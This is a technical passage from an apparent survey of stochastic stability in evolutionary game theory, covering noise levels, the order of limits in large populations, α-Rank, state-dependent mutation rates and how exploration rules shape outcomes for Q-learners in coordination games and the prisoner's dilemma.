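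When payoffs have no influence on who copies whom, this quantity is about 4,100 for a population of 100, so a mutation rate below about one in 400,000 is enough to keep the distance under 1 per cent. The bound is cautious, because the same calculation gives a distance of about 1,000 times μ, which means a rate of about one in 100,000 is low enough. Both figures are approximations because the derivation keeps only the first-order term in μ.

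The exception is a coexistence game, where the best reply to each strategy is the other one. A rare strategy does well, so the population settles into a mixture and takes a very long time to lose either strategy. Wu and colleagues show that the limit is accurate only if the mutation rate μ is below a quantity of order e^(−N)/√N, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 individuals. The limit predicts a uniform population, but at any realistic mutation rate a population of that size contains both strategies most of the time.

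Researchers have also derived general bounds on how far a change in a Markov chain's transition probabilities can move its stationary distribution. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) compares many of them and examines how they behave as the system grows. Most multiply the size of the change by a single number for the chain, called a condition number. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014) tests eight such bounds on a problem from statistical physics. Every condition number grew exponentially with the inverse of the temperature, so the bounds became useless at low temperatures, where noise is low. The two-state example illustrates the problem, since at ε = 0.001 adding only 0.00005 to the probability of leaving B raises A's share from 50 to 67 per cent.

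Ratios work better than differences for such small probabilities. Thiede and colleagues quote a bound by O'Cinneide for two chains that allow the same transitions. If no transition probability differs between the chains by more than a factor of k, no stationary share differs by more than a factor of k^L, where L is the number of states. Replacing the constants 50 and 0.05 by 1 changes the transition probabilities by factors of 50 and 20, so the shares can change by a factor of at most 50^2, or 2,500. The actual change in B's share approaches a factor of 1,000 as ε falls. With 16 states, errors of a factor of two in the constants give a bound of 65,536.

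Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Perturbed Markov Chains*, show that only the frequent transitions need to be accurate, because even large errors in the exits from a rarely visited state have little effect. But with three states, their result guarantees that each state's share of time is within 10 per cent of its true value only if the frequent transition probabilities are accurate to within about 0.02 per cent.

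They also describe a three-state chain that shows why a small probability has to be compared with the other probabilities in the process. The process alternates between the first two states, moves from them to the third with probability η, and returns with probability λ. If λ = 0.0001, the process spends 99 per cent of its time in the first two states when η is 0.000001, a hundredth of λ, but only 1 per cent when η is 0.01, a hundred times λ.

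### The wrong state, or too large a share

The limit can be wrong about which state is most common, as it is in the two-state example at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.0005 it is right about the state, but A's share is only 67 per cent instead of nearly 100. This second error matters for calculating averages, though not for identifying the more common state. If two shops each charge 1 in state A and 2 in state B, the limit implies an average price of 1, but customers pay 1.33 on average.

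Time spent away from the stochastically stable equilibrium need not be spent at a rival one. In the ten-player coordination game of the previous section, B is the better reply in more than 99.9 per cent of periods at ε = 0.1. But all ten players choose B in only 35 per cent of periods, because at least one of them is usually experimenting, and the figure would be lower with more players. Players also often mismatch under log-linear learning in the two-player version when noise is high. At a temperature of 4, both choose B 33 per cent of the time, both choose A 26 per cent of the time, and they mismatch the remaining 41 per cent. Mutual B is still the most common of the four combinations.

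Enough noise can also remove a state that exists in the limit. In the coordination game, A is worthwhile only if the opponent plays it at least two-thirds of the time. An ε-greedy opponent who prefers A plays it with probability 1 − ε/2, which is too low if ε is above two-thirds, so mutual A no longer sustains itself. In other models the threshold is much lower. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) studies a population whose strategies include always defecting. At low mutation rates, the model's equations without random fluctuations have a rest point associated with that strategy. At a mutation rate of about 0.005, this point merges with an unstable one and both disappear. An analysis that starts from the vanishing-mutation limit could therefore describe a state that does not exist at a mutation rate of 1 per cent.

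### The case for noise that does not vanish

Binmore and Samuelson object to models in which only rare mutations can move a population from one equilibrium to another. They argue that learning is itself noisy, and that this noise is the main source of randomness when mutations become very rare.

Their agents are "muddlers". From time to time, an agent compares its recent payoff, which includes a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, the agent drops its strategy and copies a randomly chosen member of the population, with a small chance of copying wrongly. Bad luck can make an agent drop a good strategy, and how often this happens does not go to zero as the mutation rate does.

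Only one agent changes strategy at a time, which makes the stationary distribution easy to calculate. Let x be the number of agents who use strategy X. Let r(x) be the probability that this number rises by one, and l(x) the probability that it falls by one. Then

π(x + 1) / π(x) = r(x) / l(x + 1).

Multiplying these ratios together gives the whole distribution at any noise level, without taking a limit. In a later version of the paper, Binmore and Samuelson emphasise that the formula works even when the noise is "bounded away from zero".

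One mutation is enough to leave either uniform state, because noisy learning can then carry the population to the other. The two states therefore have the same resistance, and the constants determine how the population divides its time between them. With some constants, it spends more time at an equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. For example, suppose that agents who reconsider drop X with probability 0.01 when everyone else uses X and 0.79 when everyone else uses Y. They drop Y with probability 0.25 when everyone else uses X and 0.5 when everyone else uses Y. Against an even mix, they drop X with probability 0.40 and Y with probability 0.375, so Y is risk-dominant.

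In a large population, however, the process selects the strategy with the lower average log probability of being dropped, where the average is taken over all possible mixes. The averages are −1.18 for X and −1.00 for Y, so the population spends nearly all its time at X, which is also the better equilibrium for everyone. Agents surrounded by other X-players almost never give up X, so the first steps away from X are very unlikely. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, the population can skip those steps if enough agents mutate at once, so only the number of mutations needed matters.

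Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) apply constant noise to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Under subgame perfection, the standard refinement of Nash equilibrium, responders accept even tiny offers, so proposers make them. Gale and colleagues argue that the payoffs make responders noisier than proposers, so learning readily leads to other Nash equilibria. They conclude that subgame perfection should not be the only prediction for laboratory experiments.

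To study persistent noise, one must specify how often agents misjudge a strategy and how this depends on payoffs, and the answer may change with these details. Taking the noise to zero requires only the resistances, which a theorist can often find by counting mistakes. Binmore and Samuelson accept the dependence on details because they think the setting in which people learn a game affects which equilibrium they reach. They still use limits, since their selection results also let the population become large.

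### When the ranking holds, and how to check

One defence of stochastic stability is that it is meant to rank states, and the ranking often survives at exploration rates far above zero. In the ten-player game, B is the better reply in 97 per cent of periods at ε = 0.3 and in 83 per cent at ε = 0.5, when players choose each action with equal probability. In a potential game, log-linear learning ranks the individual combinations of actions in the same order at every temperature T, because e^(φ/T) increases with the potential φ.

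For two states, there is a formula for how far the ranking extends. Suppose that the process leaves the stable state with probability c₁ε^r and the other state with probability c₂ε^s, where r is greater than s. The shares are equal when

ε = (c₂/c₁)^(1/(r − s)).

In the example, c₂/c₁ is 0.001 and the resistances differ by 1, so the ranking reverses at ε = 0.001. If they differed by 3, it would reverse at ε = 0.1. The reply is therefore weakest when the resistances differ by a single exploratory move, and it gets stronger as the difference grows.

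It also fails in some well-studied games. Miękisz (2019), in *Long-run behavior of games with many players*, reviews cases in which more noise, or more players at the same noise level, moves a population from one equilibrium to another. Agreement at high noise can also be uninformative. *The Inherent Randomness of Evolving Populations* (2013) reports a game in which a population of 100 stays close to an even split between two types at a mutation rate of one half. Random choice alone would produce that split, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of payoffs.

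One can calculate whether the ranking holds for a particular process. For a small chain, this means writing down the transition probabilities at the exploration rate the agents actually use, solving for the shares that stay the same after one more period, and repeating the calculation for a range of rates above and below it. For the two-state example, this ε sweep gives the table at the start of this section. On a log-log plot of the ratio of two states' shares against ε, the slope at low ε gives the difference between their stochastic potentials, and the height of the line gives the ratio of the discarded constants.

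The number of arithmetic operations needed to solve for the stationary distribution grows roughly with the cube of the number of states, so a chain with a thousand states takes about a billion operations per exploration rate. Computing the sharper bounds of Thiede and colleagues takes a similar amount of work, so when a chain is small enough to compute them, one may as well solve for the distribution itself.

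The rounding errors that Wicks and Greenwald found arise when a sweep takes ε close to zero to find the limit. They are less of a danger at the exploration rates agents use, and exact fractions avoid them in small chains. Wicks and Greenwald's algorithm cannot replace the sweep, because it begins by discarding all but the lowest power of ε in each transition probability.

Learning programs usually have too many states to solve directly. Two memoryless Q-learners with 15 prices each keep 30 estimates between them. If each estimate can take 100 values, there are 10⁶⁰ states. The alternative is to simulate the learners from different starting points at several exploration rates and compare the occupation times.

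When a single run would contain few moves between the main states, it helps to measure the exit rate from each state separately. In the two-state example at ε = 0.01, 100,000 periods in A would contain about 500 exits, and 100,000 in B about 50. With these frequencies, the two-state formula gives A's share as 9 per cent. With real learners, the simulated periods must start from the estimates that the learners typically have in each state, because their prices alone do not determine how easily a trial moves them out of it.

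## Many players: when the order of the limits changes the answer

In a large population, the number of similar configurations (complete lists of what every player does) can matter more than how favourable each one is. Suppose log-linear learners can be in one configuration with potential 1 or in any of 1,000 configurations with potential 0.9. By the Gibbs formula, the first is e^(0.1/T) times as likely as any single one of the others. At a temperature T of 0.05, this factor is about 7.4, so the best configuration has 7.4/1,007.4 of the probability, or 0.7 per cent. At T = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000 and the share is 96 per cent. The best configuration is the only stochastically stable one, but it has less than half the probability at any temperature above 0.0145.

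Adding players makes such imbalances larger, because each new player is another who might deviate. If every player independently makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, a group of ten is free of mistakes in 90 per cent of periods, but a group of 1,000 in only 0.004 per cent, even though about 990 of its members are doing the same thing in any given period.

Stochastic stability is defined by fixing the number of players and letting the noise go to zero. Fixing the noise and letting the number of players grow instead can give a different result.

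### Ensemble stability

No single configuration has much probability in a large population, so *Statistical mechanics of spatial evolutionary games* (Miękisz) considers a configuration together with its small variations. At a given noise level, a configuration is δ-ensemble stable if, in every sufficiently large population, each player departs from it with probability less than δ. It is low-noise ensemble stable if, for every δ > 0, it is δ-ensemble stable once the noise is low enough.

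Miękisz applies the definition to players on a square grid whose opposite edges join up, so that everyone has four neighbours. Each player uses one strategy against all four and adds up the payoffs. The following payoffs to the row player have the properties of Miękisz's first example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The potential of a configuration is the sum of these payoffs over all neighbouring pairs. The configurations where everyone plays B and where everyone plays C tie for the highest potential, so both are stochastically stable, and each has probability one half in the zero-noise limit.

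They differ in how many cheap mistakes they allow. When everyone plays C, a player who switches to A or to B lowers the potential by 4. When everyone plays B, a switch to C also costs 4, but a switch to A costs 8. Each player thus has two cheap deviations from all-C and only one from all-B. If deviations are rare and far apart, the configurations near all-C have a total weight of about (1 + 2e^(−4/T))^N relative to all-C itself, where N is the number of players. For all-B the figure is (1 + e^(−4/T))^N. The ratio of the two is roughly e^(N · e^(−4/T)), which gives these shares of time near all-C:

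| Players | T = 0.5 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 61% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 83% |

C becomes dominant as the population grows (down each column), and the shares return to one half as the noise falls (along each row). Miękisz proves that all-C is low-noise ensemble stable, so at any low but fixed noise level, a large enough population almost never plays B, even though B is stochastically stable. These shares describe an infinite run, and a large population may take far too long to move between B and C for anyone to observe the change.

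An exact tie is a special case, so Miękisz also gives B a small bonus h, which raises its payoff against itself to 2 + h. The grid has 2N neighbouring pairs, so the bonus multiplies the weight of all-B by e^(2Nh/T). C then prevails in a large population only if e^(−4/T) is greater than 2h/T. With h = 0.00001, this holds at temperatures above about 0.40. A large population therefore plays C at T = 0.5 but switches to B if the temperature drops below about 0.40. Miękisz describes this as a phase transition, the physicists' term for an abrupt change such as freezing.

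This happens only when the bonus h is very small. B prevails once h exceeds about 0.00008 at T = 0.5, or about 0.003 at T = 0.8. So in this game, the number of deviations that lose little payoff decides the outcome only when the two conventions are almost equally good.

A dominated strategy can also have this effect. If A's payoff against itself falls from 1.5 to 0, A is dominated, because C earns more against every opponent. Without A, all-B and all-C would have equally many deviations that lose little payoff, and the bonus would make B prevail at every low noise level. With A available, C still prevails at intermediate noise, because players at all-C can switch to A by mistake and lose little payoff. Miękisz contrasts this with a model by Myatt and Wallace in which a dominated strategy changes which equilibrium is stochastically stable. There, the dominated strategy is an intermediate step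 that makes it easier to leave the equilibrium that would otherwise prevail.

In *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games*, Miękisz shows that when each game has three players, two strategies are enough for some configurations to be stochastically stable but not low-noise ensemble stable. Most of these comparisons rely on the Gibbs formula, which requires a potential. Miękisz calls finding the stationary distributions of spatial games without a potential an important open problem.

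### Lucky pairings

The two limits can also give different answers when the two equilibria are not close to tied. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, each player's payoff is an average over all possible opponents, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable. Robson and Vega-Redondo changed one assumption by having the players form random pairs each period, play once, and compare the average payoffs the two strategies actually earned.

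In the earlier coordination game, A earns 4 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 2 against B. If two players in an all-B population switch to A by mistake and are paired with each other, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2. With enough lucky pairings, A can then take over without another mistake.

Leaving all-A takes more mistakes. Suppose k of the n players switch to B. They do best if each meets an A-player. They then earn 3 each, and the A-players average 4(n − 2k)/(n − k), which is below 3 only if k is more than a fifth of n. In a population of 100, leaving all-A takes 21 mistakes and leaving all-B takes two, so all-A is stochastically stable. It is also the efficient equilibrium, because it pays everyone more than all-B does.

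Miękisz, in *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*, fixes the mistake rate and enlarges the population instead. One player at a time reconsiders, and with probability ε picks the strategy that earned less. In a large population, luck in the pairings averages out, so A does better only when more than about two-thirds of the players use it. A few lucky pairings are no longer enough to reach that share. Miękisz proves that, at any low enough mistake rate, a sufficiently large population nearly always has only a small fraction of A-players. The risk-dominant equilibrium prevails, although the efficient one is stochastically stable.

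Very small populations also favour B. With four players, a single B-player among three A-players earns 3 while the A-players average 8/3, so one mistake is enough to leave all-A. Leaving all-B still takes two. Miękisz combines these results in the lecture notes *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*. At a low fixed noise level, the population mostly plays B when it is very small, A when it is larger, and B again when it is very large. The size at which it returns to B grows without bound as the noise goes to zero.

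The timing of revisions also matters. Miękisz finds that A prevails in both limits if all players revise at the same time. When two A-players meet, they have the highest average payoff for that period, and everyone adopts A before the two can be matched with other players.

### When the two orders agree

For a broad class of learning rules, the order of the limits makes no difference. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, studies games with two strategies in which agents reconsider one at a time and usually choose the better strategy. Let η be the noise level. The result requires that

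1. as η goes to zero, an agent who reconsiders picks the strategy with the higher payoff with a probability that approaches 1;
2. the probability of picking a strategy that earns d less shrinks like e^(−c(d)/η), where the cost c(d) is positive for every positive d;
3. a larger loss never has a lower cost.

Agents who make every mistake with the same probability ε satisfy these conditions, with c(d) = 1 and η = 1/ln(1/ε). So do agents who use Boltzmann exploration on actual payoffs, with c(d) = d.

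Under these conditions, Sandholm proves that the probability of each population state shrinks at the same exponential rate whether the noise goes to zero first, the population goes to infinity first, or both change together. A population state is the fraction of agents who use each strategy, so it groups many configurations. A state also counts as stochastically stable if nearby states keep a positive share of the probability, since at fixed noise a few agents are always making mistakes.

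The coordination game shows why the order of the limits does not matter. Suppose agents compare average payoffs against the whole population and make mistakes with probability ε. To get from all-B to all-A, the population must take about 2N/3 steps against the agents' preferences and then N/3 steps with them. The ratio of time near all-A to time near all-B is therefore about (ε/(1 − ε))^(N/3). For 30 agents and ε = 0.1, that is about three in ten billion. The ratio goes to zero both as ε → 0 with N fixed and as N → ∞ with ε fixed.

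The Robson and Vega-Redondo model does not meet the first condition. An unlucky set of pairings can make the better strategy look worse, and the probability of this does not go to zero as the mistake rate does.

Imitation fails the first condition too, because an agent cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) uses the example of the Hawk-Dove game, in which it pays to be aggressive towards peaceful opponents and peaceful towards aggressive ones. This is a coexistence game, so a large population very rarely loses either strategy, but only a mutation can bring a lost strategy back. If the mutation rate goes to zero first, mutations become even rarer than these losses, and the population spends nearly all its time using a single strategy. If the population grows to infinity first, the losses become rarer than mutations,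 and the population spends nearly all its time close to the equilibrium mixture of the two.

Sandholm removes the disagreement by adding committed agents, at least one for each strategy, who never switch, so agents can always find either strategy to copy. Every order of limits then gives the same answer as the original model does when the population grows first. The model with committed agents also gives this answer without mutations.

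When the two limits differ, the choice between them depends on the application. Binmore and Samuelson prefer the large-population limit for economics, because people experiment and make errors too often for either to be treated as vanishingly rare. Sandholm broadly agrees, but notes that the small-noise limit may suit biology, where genetic mutations can be very rare.

Even when both orders of limits select the same strategy, a population at a particular noise level may play a different one. In the grid game with a bonus of 0.00001, both orders select B because the noise goes to zero in each, but a large population at T = 0.5 plays C. Sandholm's theorem covers only two strategies. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) begins a similar analysis for any number of strategies, with the noise fixed and the population growing, but leaves the comparison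 of the two orders to future work. The order of limits can also matter for Q-learners, which have both an exploration rate and a learning rate.

### Reducing a population to its uniform states

Biologists and computer scientists often take the small-mutation limit first because it makes the calculation much easier. When players imitate one another, the population is uniform almost all the time in that limit, so one can ignore the mixed states except as routes between uniform ones.

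*Imitation processes with small mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) turned this into a general method. For a game with K strategies, the method uses a Markov chain with only K states, one for each uniform population. The probability of moving from "all play i" to "all play j" is the probability that a single j-player in a population of i-players eventually takes over, which biologists call the fixation probability. The stationary distribution of this small chain gives the limit of the full chain's stationary distribution as mutations become rare. A population of 100 with ten strategies has about four trillion possible states, and the method reduces them to ten. *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”* (McAvoy, 2015) extends the result to a wider class of imitation processes.

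Unlike in models where agents choose best replies, any uniform population here can change after a single mutation if every fixation probability is positive. All the uniform states then have the same stochastic potential, so all of them are stochastically stable. The fixation probabilities determine how much time the population spends in each.

In Wu and colleagues' imitation process, the ratio of time spent at all-A to time spent at all-B depends on the payoff difference between the strategies, summed over every possible mix. For ten players in the coordination game, the sum is −7 and the ratio is e^(−7β), where β measures how strongly payoffs influence who copies whom. The population spends 33 per cent of its time at all-A when β = 0.1, and 0.09 per cent when β = 1. When the same ten players choose best replies with occasional mistakes, all-A's share goes to zero.

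Wu and colleagues put an upper bound of order 1/(N ln N) on the mutation rate for most games. A successful takeover needs about N ln N steps in games without stable coexistence, so staying below the bound makes a second mutation unlikely during a takeover. The required rate falls somewhat faster than the population grows. When payoffs do not influence copying, the rate that keeps the error below 1 per cent is about one in six million for 1,000 individuals, compared with one in 400,000 for 100.

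Coexistence games such as Hawk-Dove normally require far lower mutation rates, but Wu and colleagues find that a rate of order 1/(N ln N) is enough for these games too if payoffs matter less in larger populations, so that N times β stays constant. In *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) study games with any finite number of actions and give conditions under which imitation selects a unique equilibrium as mutations become rare and the population becomes large.

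### α-Rank

The same reduction underlies *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019), a method for ranking artificial agents when the best choice for each depends on what the others do. Computing a Nash equilibrium for such games is intractable in general, but α-Rank runs in time polynomial in the number of strategy profiles, where a profile names one strategy per player.

The method models each player as a separate population. The members of a population are copies of the strategies available to that player, and they mutate and imitate one another. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), which applies the method, explains that rare mutations let the user treat a strategy's fitness as its payoff against the other players' current strategies. The calculation then has three steps.

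1. Make each strategy profile a state of a Markov chain.
2. For each change of strategy by one player, calculate the probability that a single mutant using the new strategy takes over that player's population.
3. Compute the stationary distribution and rank the profiles by their shares.

A mutant with a payoff advantage of g takes over a population of m with probability (1 − e^(−αg)) / (1 − e^(−αmg)). The parameter α, which is unrelated to the learning rate, controls how strongly payoffs affect survival. With m = 51 and α = 0.04, a mutant that earns 1 more than the others takes over 4.5 per cent of the time, and one that earns 1 less takes over 0.6 per cent of the time.

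In a potential game, the resulting shares follow the Gibbs distribution with T = 1/(α(m − 1)). The values above give T = 0.5, so in the two-player coordination game α-Rank assigns 85 per cent of the time to mutual B and 11.5 per cent to mutual A. It ranks mutual B first although mutual A gives both players twice the payoff. Raising m at a fixed α lowers T, so the shares depend on a population size that the user chooses.

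α-Rank can also handle games in which play never settles. In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever profile they are in, the loser gains by switching, so play cycles through all four. Omidshafiei and colleagues base their ranking on sets of profiles like this, which they call Markov-Conley chains. Players can move around within such a set by profitable switches but cannot leave it by them, so it is a recurrent class of the process in which only profitable switches occur. By symmetry, each of the four profiles in matching pennies gets a quarter of the time.

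The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. Twenty players with five strategies each have about 95 trillion profiles, too many for an exact calculation. *α^α-Rank* (2019) uses stochastic optimisation to extend the method to larger games.

The mutation rate does not appear in the final ranking because the method takes it to zero. This is harmless if the ranking is only meant to score agents consistently. But if the shares are meant to predict how often real populations of learners use each profile, mutations must be rare enough for one takeover to finish before the next begins. With frequent mutations, each population would contain several strategies at once, and a strategy's fitness would depend on the whole mix of opponents instead of on a single profile.

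## How the selected state depends on the way agents explore

In the models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young, players experiment at the same rate whatever payoff they earn. Bergin and Lipman (1996) found this hard to accept in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. They argued that people should experiment less when they are doing well or have a lot of experience, and that if mutations represent errors instead of experiments, people should make more of them in complicated situations. They proved that once mutation rates can differ between states, vanishing mutations can select any recurrent class of the mutation-free process.

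### Rates that reverse the prediction

In the ten-player coordination game, leaving all-A takes four mistakes and leaving all-B takes seven, so all-B is stochastically stable. If players instead make mistakes with probability ε² when A is the better reply and ε when B is, leaving all-A has a resistance of 8 and leaving all-B has a resistance of 7, so all-A becomes stochastically stable. At ε = 0.01, this change raises the share of time spent in all-A from less than one in a million to about 98 per cent.

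If the mistake probability is ε^k when A is the better reply, all-A is selected whenever 4k exceeds 7. Bergin and Lipman analyse a similar game with equilibria that pay 8 and 6, where an exponent above 1.5 reverses the prediction for a large population. They suggest that the rates might differ in this direction because players at the better equilibrium already earn the highest payoff in the game and so have little to gain from experimenting, while players at the worse one may experiment in the hope of reaching the better one.

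Their theorem covers any learning process with finitely many states and almost any way in which mutations might affect it. It requires that

1. the process approaches its mutation-free version smoothly as the rates go to zero;
2. mutations allow it to get from any state to any other;
3. the chance of leaving a state depends only on the mutation rate in that state.

Bergin and Lipman show that for any stationary distribution of the mutation-free process, some sequence of mutation rates, all going to zero, makes the long-run distribution converge to it. The choice of rates can therefore select a single recurrent class or divide the time among several in any proportion.

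The proof is easiest to follow with two absorbing states, X and Y, that share a small fixed amount of mutation. If one state gets none of it, the process never leaves that state after arriving, so it spends all its time there in the long run. The shares of time change continuously as the division of mutation changes, so every split of time between X and Y occurs at some division, however small the total amount of mutation. With more than two states, Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point theorem to show that the possible divisions still produce every distribution of time across the states.

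This works only if the rates go to zero at different speeds. Rates that are fixed multiples of a common ε leave the resistances unchanged, though the multiples can still affect behaviour at a positive ε. For example, if the ten players make mistakes with probability ε/1000 when A is the better reply and ε when B is, all-B remains stochastically stable, but the group spends most of its time at all-A until ε falls below about 0.00012.

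### Deriving the rates from a model of the agent

Bergin and Lipman take the theorem to mean that researchers need to explain why mutations occur and derive the rates from that explanation, though one could also read it as proof that mutations are useless for choosing among equilibria. They do not say which rates are reasonable. Someone who regards mutations as pure noise can defend equal rates, but someone who regards them as experiments can argue that those that reduce payoffs more should become rare faster. Bergin and Lipman also cite work by Blume in which the mutation rate in a state falls quickly with the number of visits. Several long-run outcomes are then possible again, because the states the process visits early become harder to leave.

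Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, replied with a model in which players influence their own mistake rates. Avoiding mistakes takes effort, and a player balances this control cost against the payoff that a mistake would lose. Mistakes are then rarer where they lose more, which favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the coordination game, a lone deviation loses 1 at mutual A and 2 at mutual B. Players therefore make fewer mistakes at B, and in a large group it also takes more mistakes to leave B than to leave A. These two properties go together because the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric two-action coordination game is the one where a lone deviation loses more.

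*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) accepts the result but argues that it depends on players attending to payoff losses when they set their mutation rates, rather than on control costs. Players who attended to their current earnings instead would have less reason to experiment at mutual A, where they earn 4, than at mutual B, where they earn 2. Modelling the agent therefore restores a definite prediction, but the prediction depends on what the agent responds to.

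This analysis is easier to apply to learning programs than to people, because the programs' exploration rules are written in their code. Under ε-greedy exploration, every exploratory move has resistance 1. Under Boltzmann exploration with ε = e^(−1/τ), a move's resistance is the gap between its estimated value and the highest estimated value.

### Uniform and Boltzmann exploration in the same game

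These two rules can select opposite outcomes. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting against a defector is only slightly better than cooperating.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0.8, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Two Q-learners without memory play this game with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 1, so a learner's estimate for each action is the payoff it received the last time it took that action. Without exploration, there are two absorbing states. In one, both learners cooperate, with estimates of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. In the other, both defect, with estimates of 1 for defecting and 0.8 for cooperating.

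If one learner tries defecting while both cooperate, it earns 2.5 and keeps defecting. The other learner has just earned 0.8 by cooperating, so it switches to defecting too. The first learner's estimate for defecting then falls to 1, and it returns to cooperating, which it still estimates at 2. It earns only 0.8 against a defector and switches back. Both then defect, so a single exploratory move is enough to end cooperation.

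To leave mutual defection, both learners must try cooperating in the same period. A learner that tries it alone earns 0.8, which matches its existing estimate. If both try it together, both earn 2 and continue to cooperate. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) finds the same obstacle in simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where learners can get stuck in long phases of mostly mutual defection and need simultaneous experiments to get out.

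| Transition | Moves needed | Gap for each move | Resistance, ε-greedy | Resistance, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving defection | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Leaving cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Defection is harder to leave under ε-greedy exploration and is the only stochastically stable state. Under Boltzmann exploration, cooperation is the only stochastically stable state because two small mistakes are more likely than one large one.

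The difference is already large at moderate exploration rates. The ε-greedy learners spend about 0.25 per cent of their time in the cooperative state at ε = 0.01, while the Boltzmann learners spend about 99 per cent of their time there at a temperature of 0.1. A defecting Boltzmann learner tries cooperating in 12 per cent of periods, so both learners soon try it at the same time, whereas a cooperating one tries defecting in only 0.005 per cent of periods.

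Boltzmann exploration does not select cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating against a defector. With a learning rate of 1 and a discount factor of 0, leaving cooperation has resistance R − P and leaving defection has resistance 2(P − S). Cooperation is selected if

R − P > 2(P − S).

With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, both sides equal 2, so both states are stochastically stable.

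Both learners must also use the rule. Suppose one learner in the example switches to ε-greedy exploration with ε = e^(−1/τ). Its move out of defection now has resistance 1 instead of 0.2, which raises the total for leaving defection to 1.2. Leaving cooperation still has resistance 1, so defection is the selected state.

### Slower learning

With a learning rate below 1, trying an action once may not be enough to change which action a learner rates highest. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) analyses Q-learners without memory in the limit as they stop experimenting. Xu and Zhao say that Waltman and Kaymak began this line of work in 2007 with a learning rate of 1, and that Dolgopolov extended it to any learning rate, with a discount factor of 0.

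With uniform exploration, the learners end up defecting at every learning rate. This follows from the tree method and two facts that Xu and Zhao prove for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. First, leaving the state in which the learners defect and have accurate estimates takes two exploratory moves. Second, the learners can reach that state from any other absorbing state through one or more transitions that each take one exploratory move. With m absorbing states, a tree rooted at the accurate defection state therefore has m − 1 arrows of resistance 1, for a total of m − 1. A tree with any other root must include an arrow leaving the accurate defection state, which has resistance of at least 2, so its total is at least m. Xu and Zhao use the same kind of argument to show that memoryless pricing learners end up at the competitive price.

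Dolgopolov shows that mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable under Boltzmann exploration. Whether the learners cooperate or defect depends on a closed-form relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs. Dolgopolov also applies the analysis to pairs of learners that differ from each other or explore in different ways.

The learning rate affects how many trials a learner needs before it changes its preferred action. In the first section's example, mutual cooperation pays 3 and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. If cooperating learners estimate the payoff of defecting at 1, one trial raises that estimate to 1 + 4α, which is above 3 only if α is greater than one half. At α = 0.1, one learner needs seven such trials before it prefers to defect. The gap between its estimates for the two actions shrinks from 2 at the first trial to 0.13 at the last, and the seven gaps add up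 to a total resistance of 6.9 for this route.

In the other direction, learners who defect with an estimate of 0 for cooperating need four simultaneous trials, with a total resistance of 4.6. Both totals would be 2 at a learning rate of 1, so slower learning changes the two resistances by different amounts. These totals alone do not determine which behaviour is selected, because the learners come to rest after each trial and the trees must include all the intermediate states.

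Under uniform exploration, by contrast, each of the seven trials has resistance 1 regardless of the gap, and the learner's raised estimate does not fade while it continues to cooperate. The trials can therefore happen far apart, and each one is an easy exit from the state the previous one produced.

Xu and Zhao conclude that Boltzmann exploration inherently favours collusion, because in a collusive state the estimates for competitive actions are often very low, and the learners then almost never try them. Their own theorem excludes Boltzmann exploration, although it allows the exploration probability to depend on the estimates as long as that probability stays between two fixed multiples of ε.

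The zero-temperature limit may also poorly predict how Boltzmann learners behave at the temperatures they use. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) studies the prisoner's dilemma at a temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. Earlier models predicted that the learners would reach a single equilibrium within a few hundred steps. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.8, some pairs instead appeared to settle on cooperation for an entire 100,000-step run, although this phase was temporary. Learners can also develop oscillations that appear only after millions of steps.

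### Exploration that depends on success

Boltzmann exploration responds to how much a particular mistake would lose. Wang and Wu study a rule that responds to how well the player is doing overall. Each player has a belief about how the others behave and plays close to a best response to it for a fixed number of periods, called an epoch. At the end of the epoch, the player may run a statistical test of whether the others' observed behaviour fits the belief. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player usually keeps it, but draws a new one anyway with probability

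ξ^f(V),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the total discounted payoff that the player expects, and f is an increasing function chosen by the designer. With f(V) = V and ξ = 0.1, a player who expects 2 explores 1 per cent of the time and one who expects 4 explores 0.01 per cent of the time.

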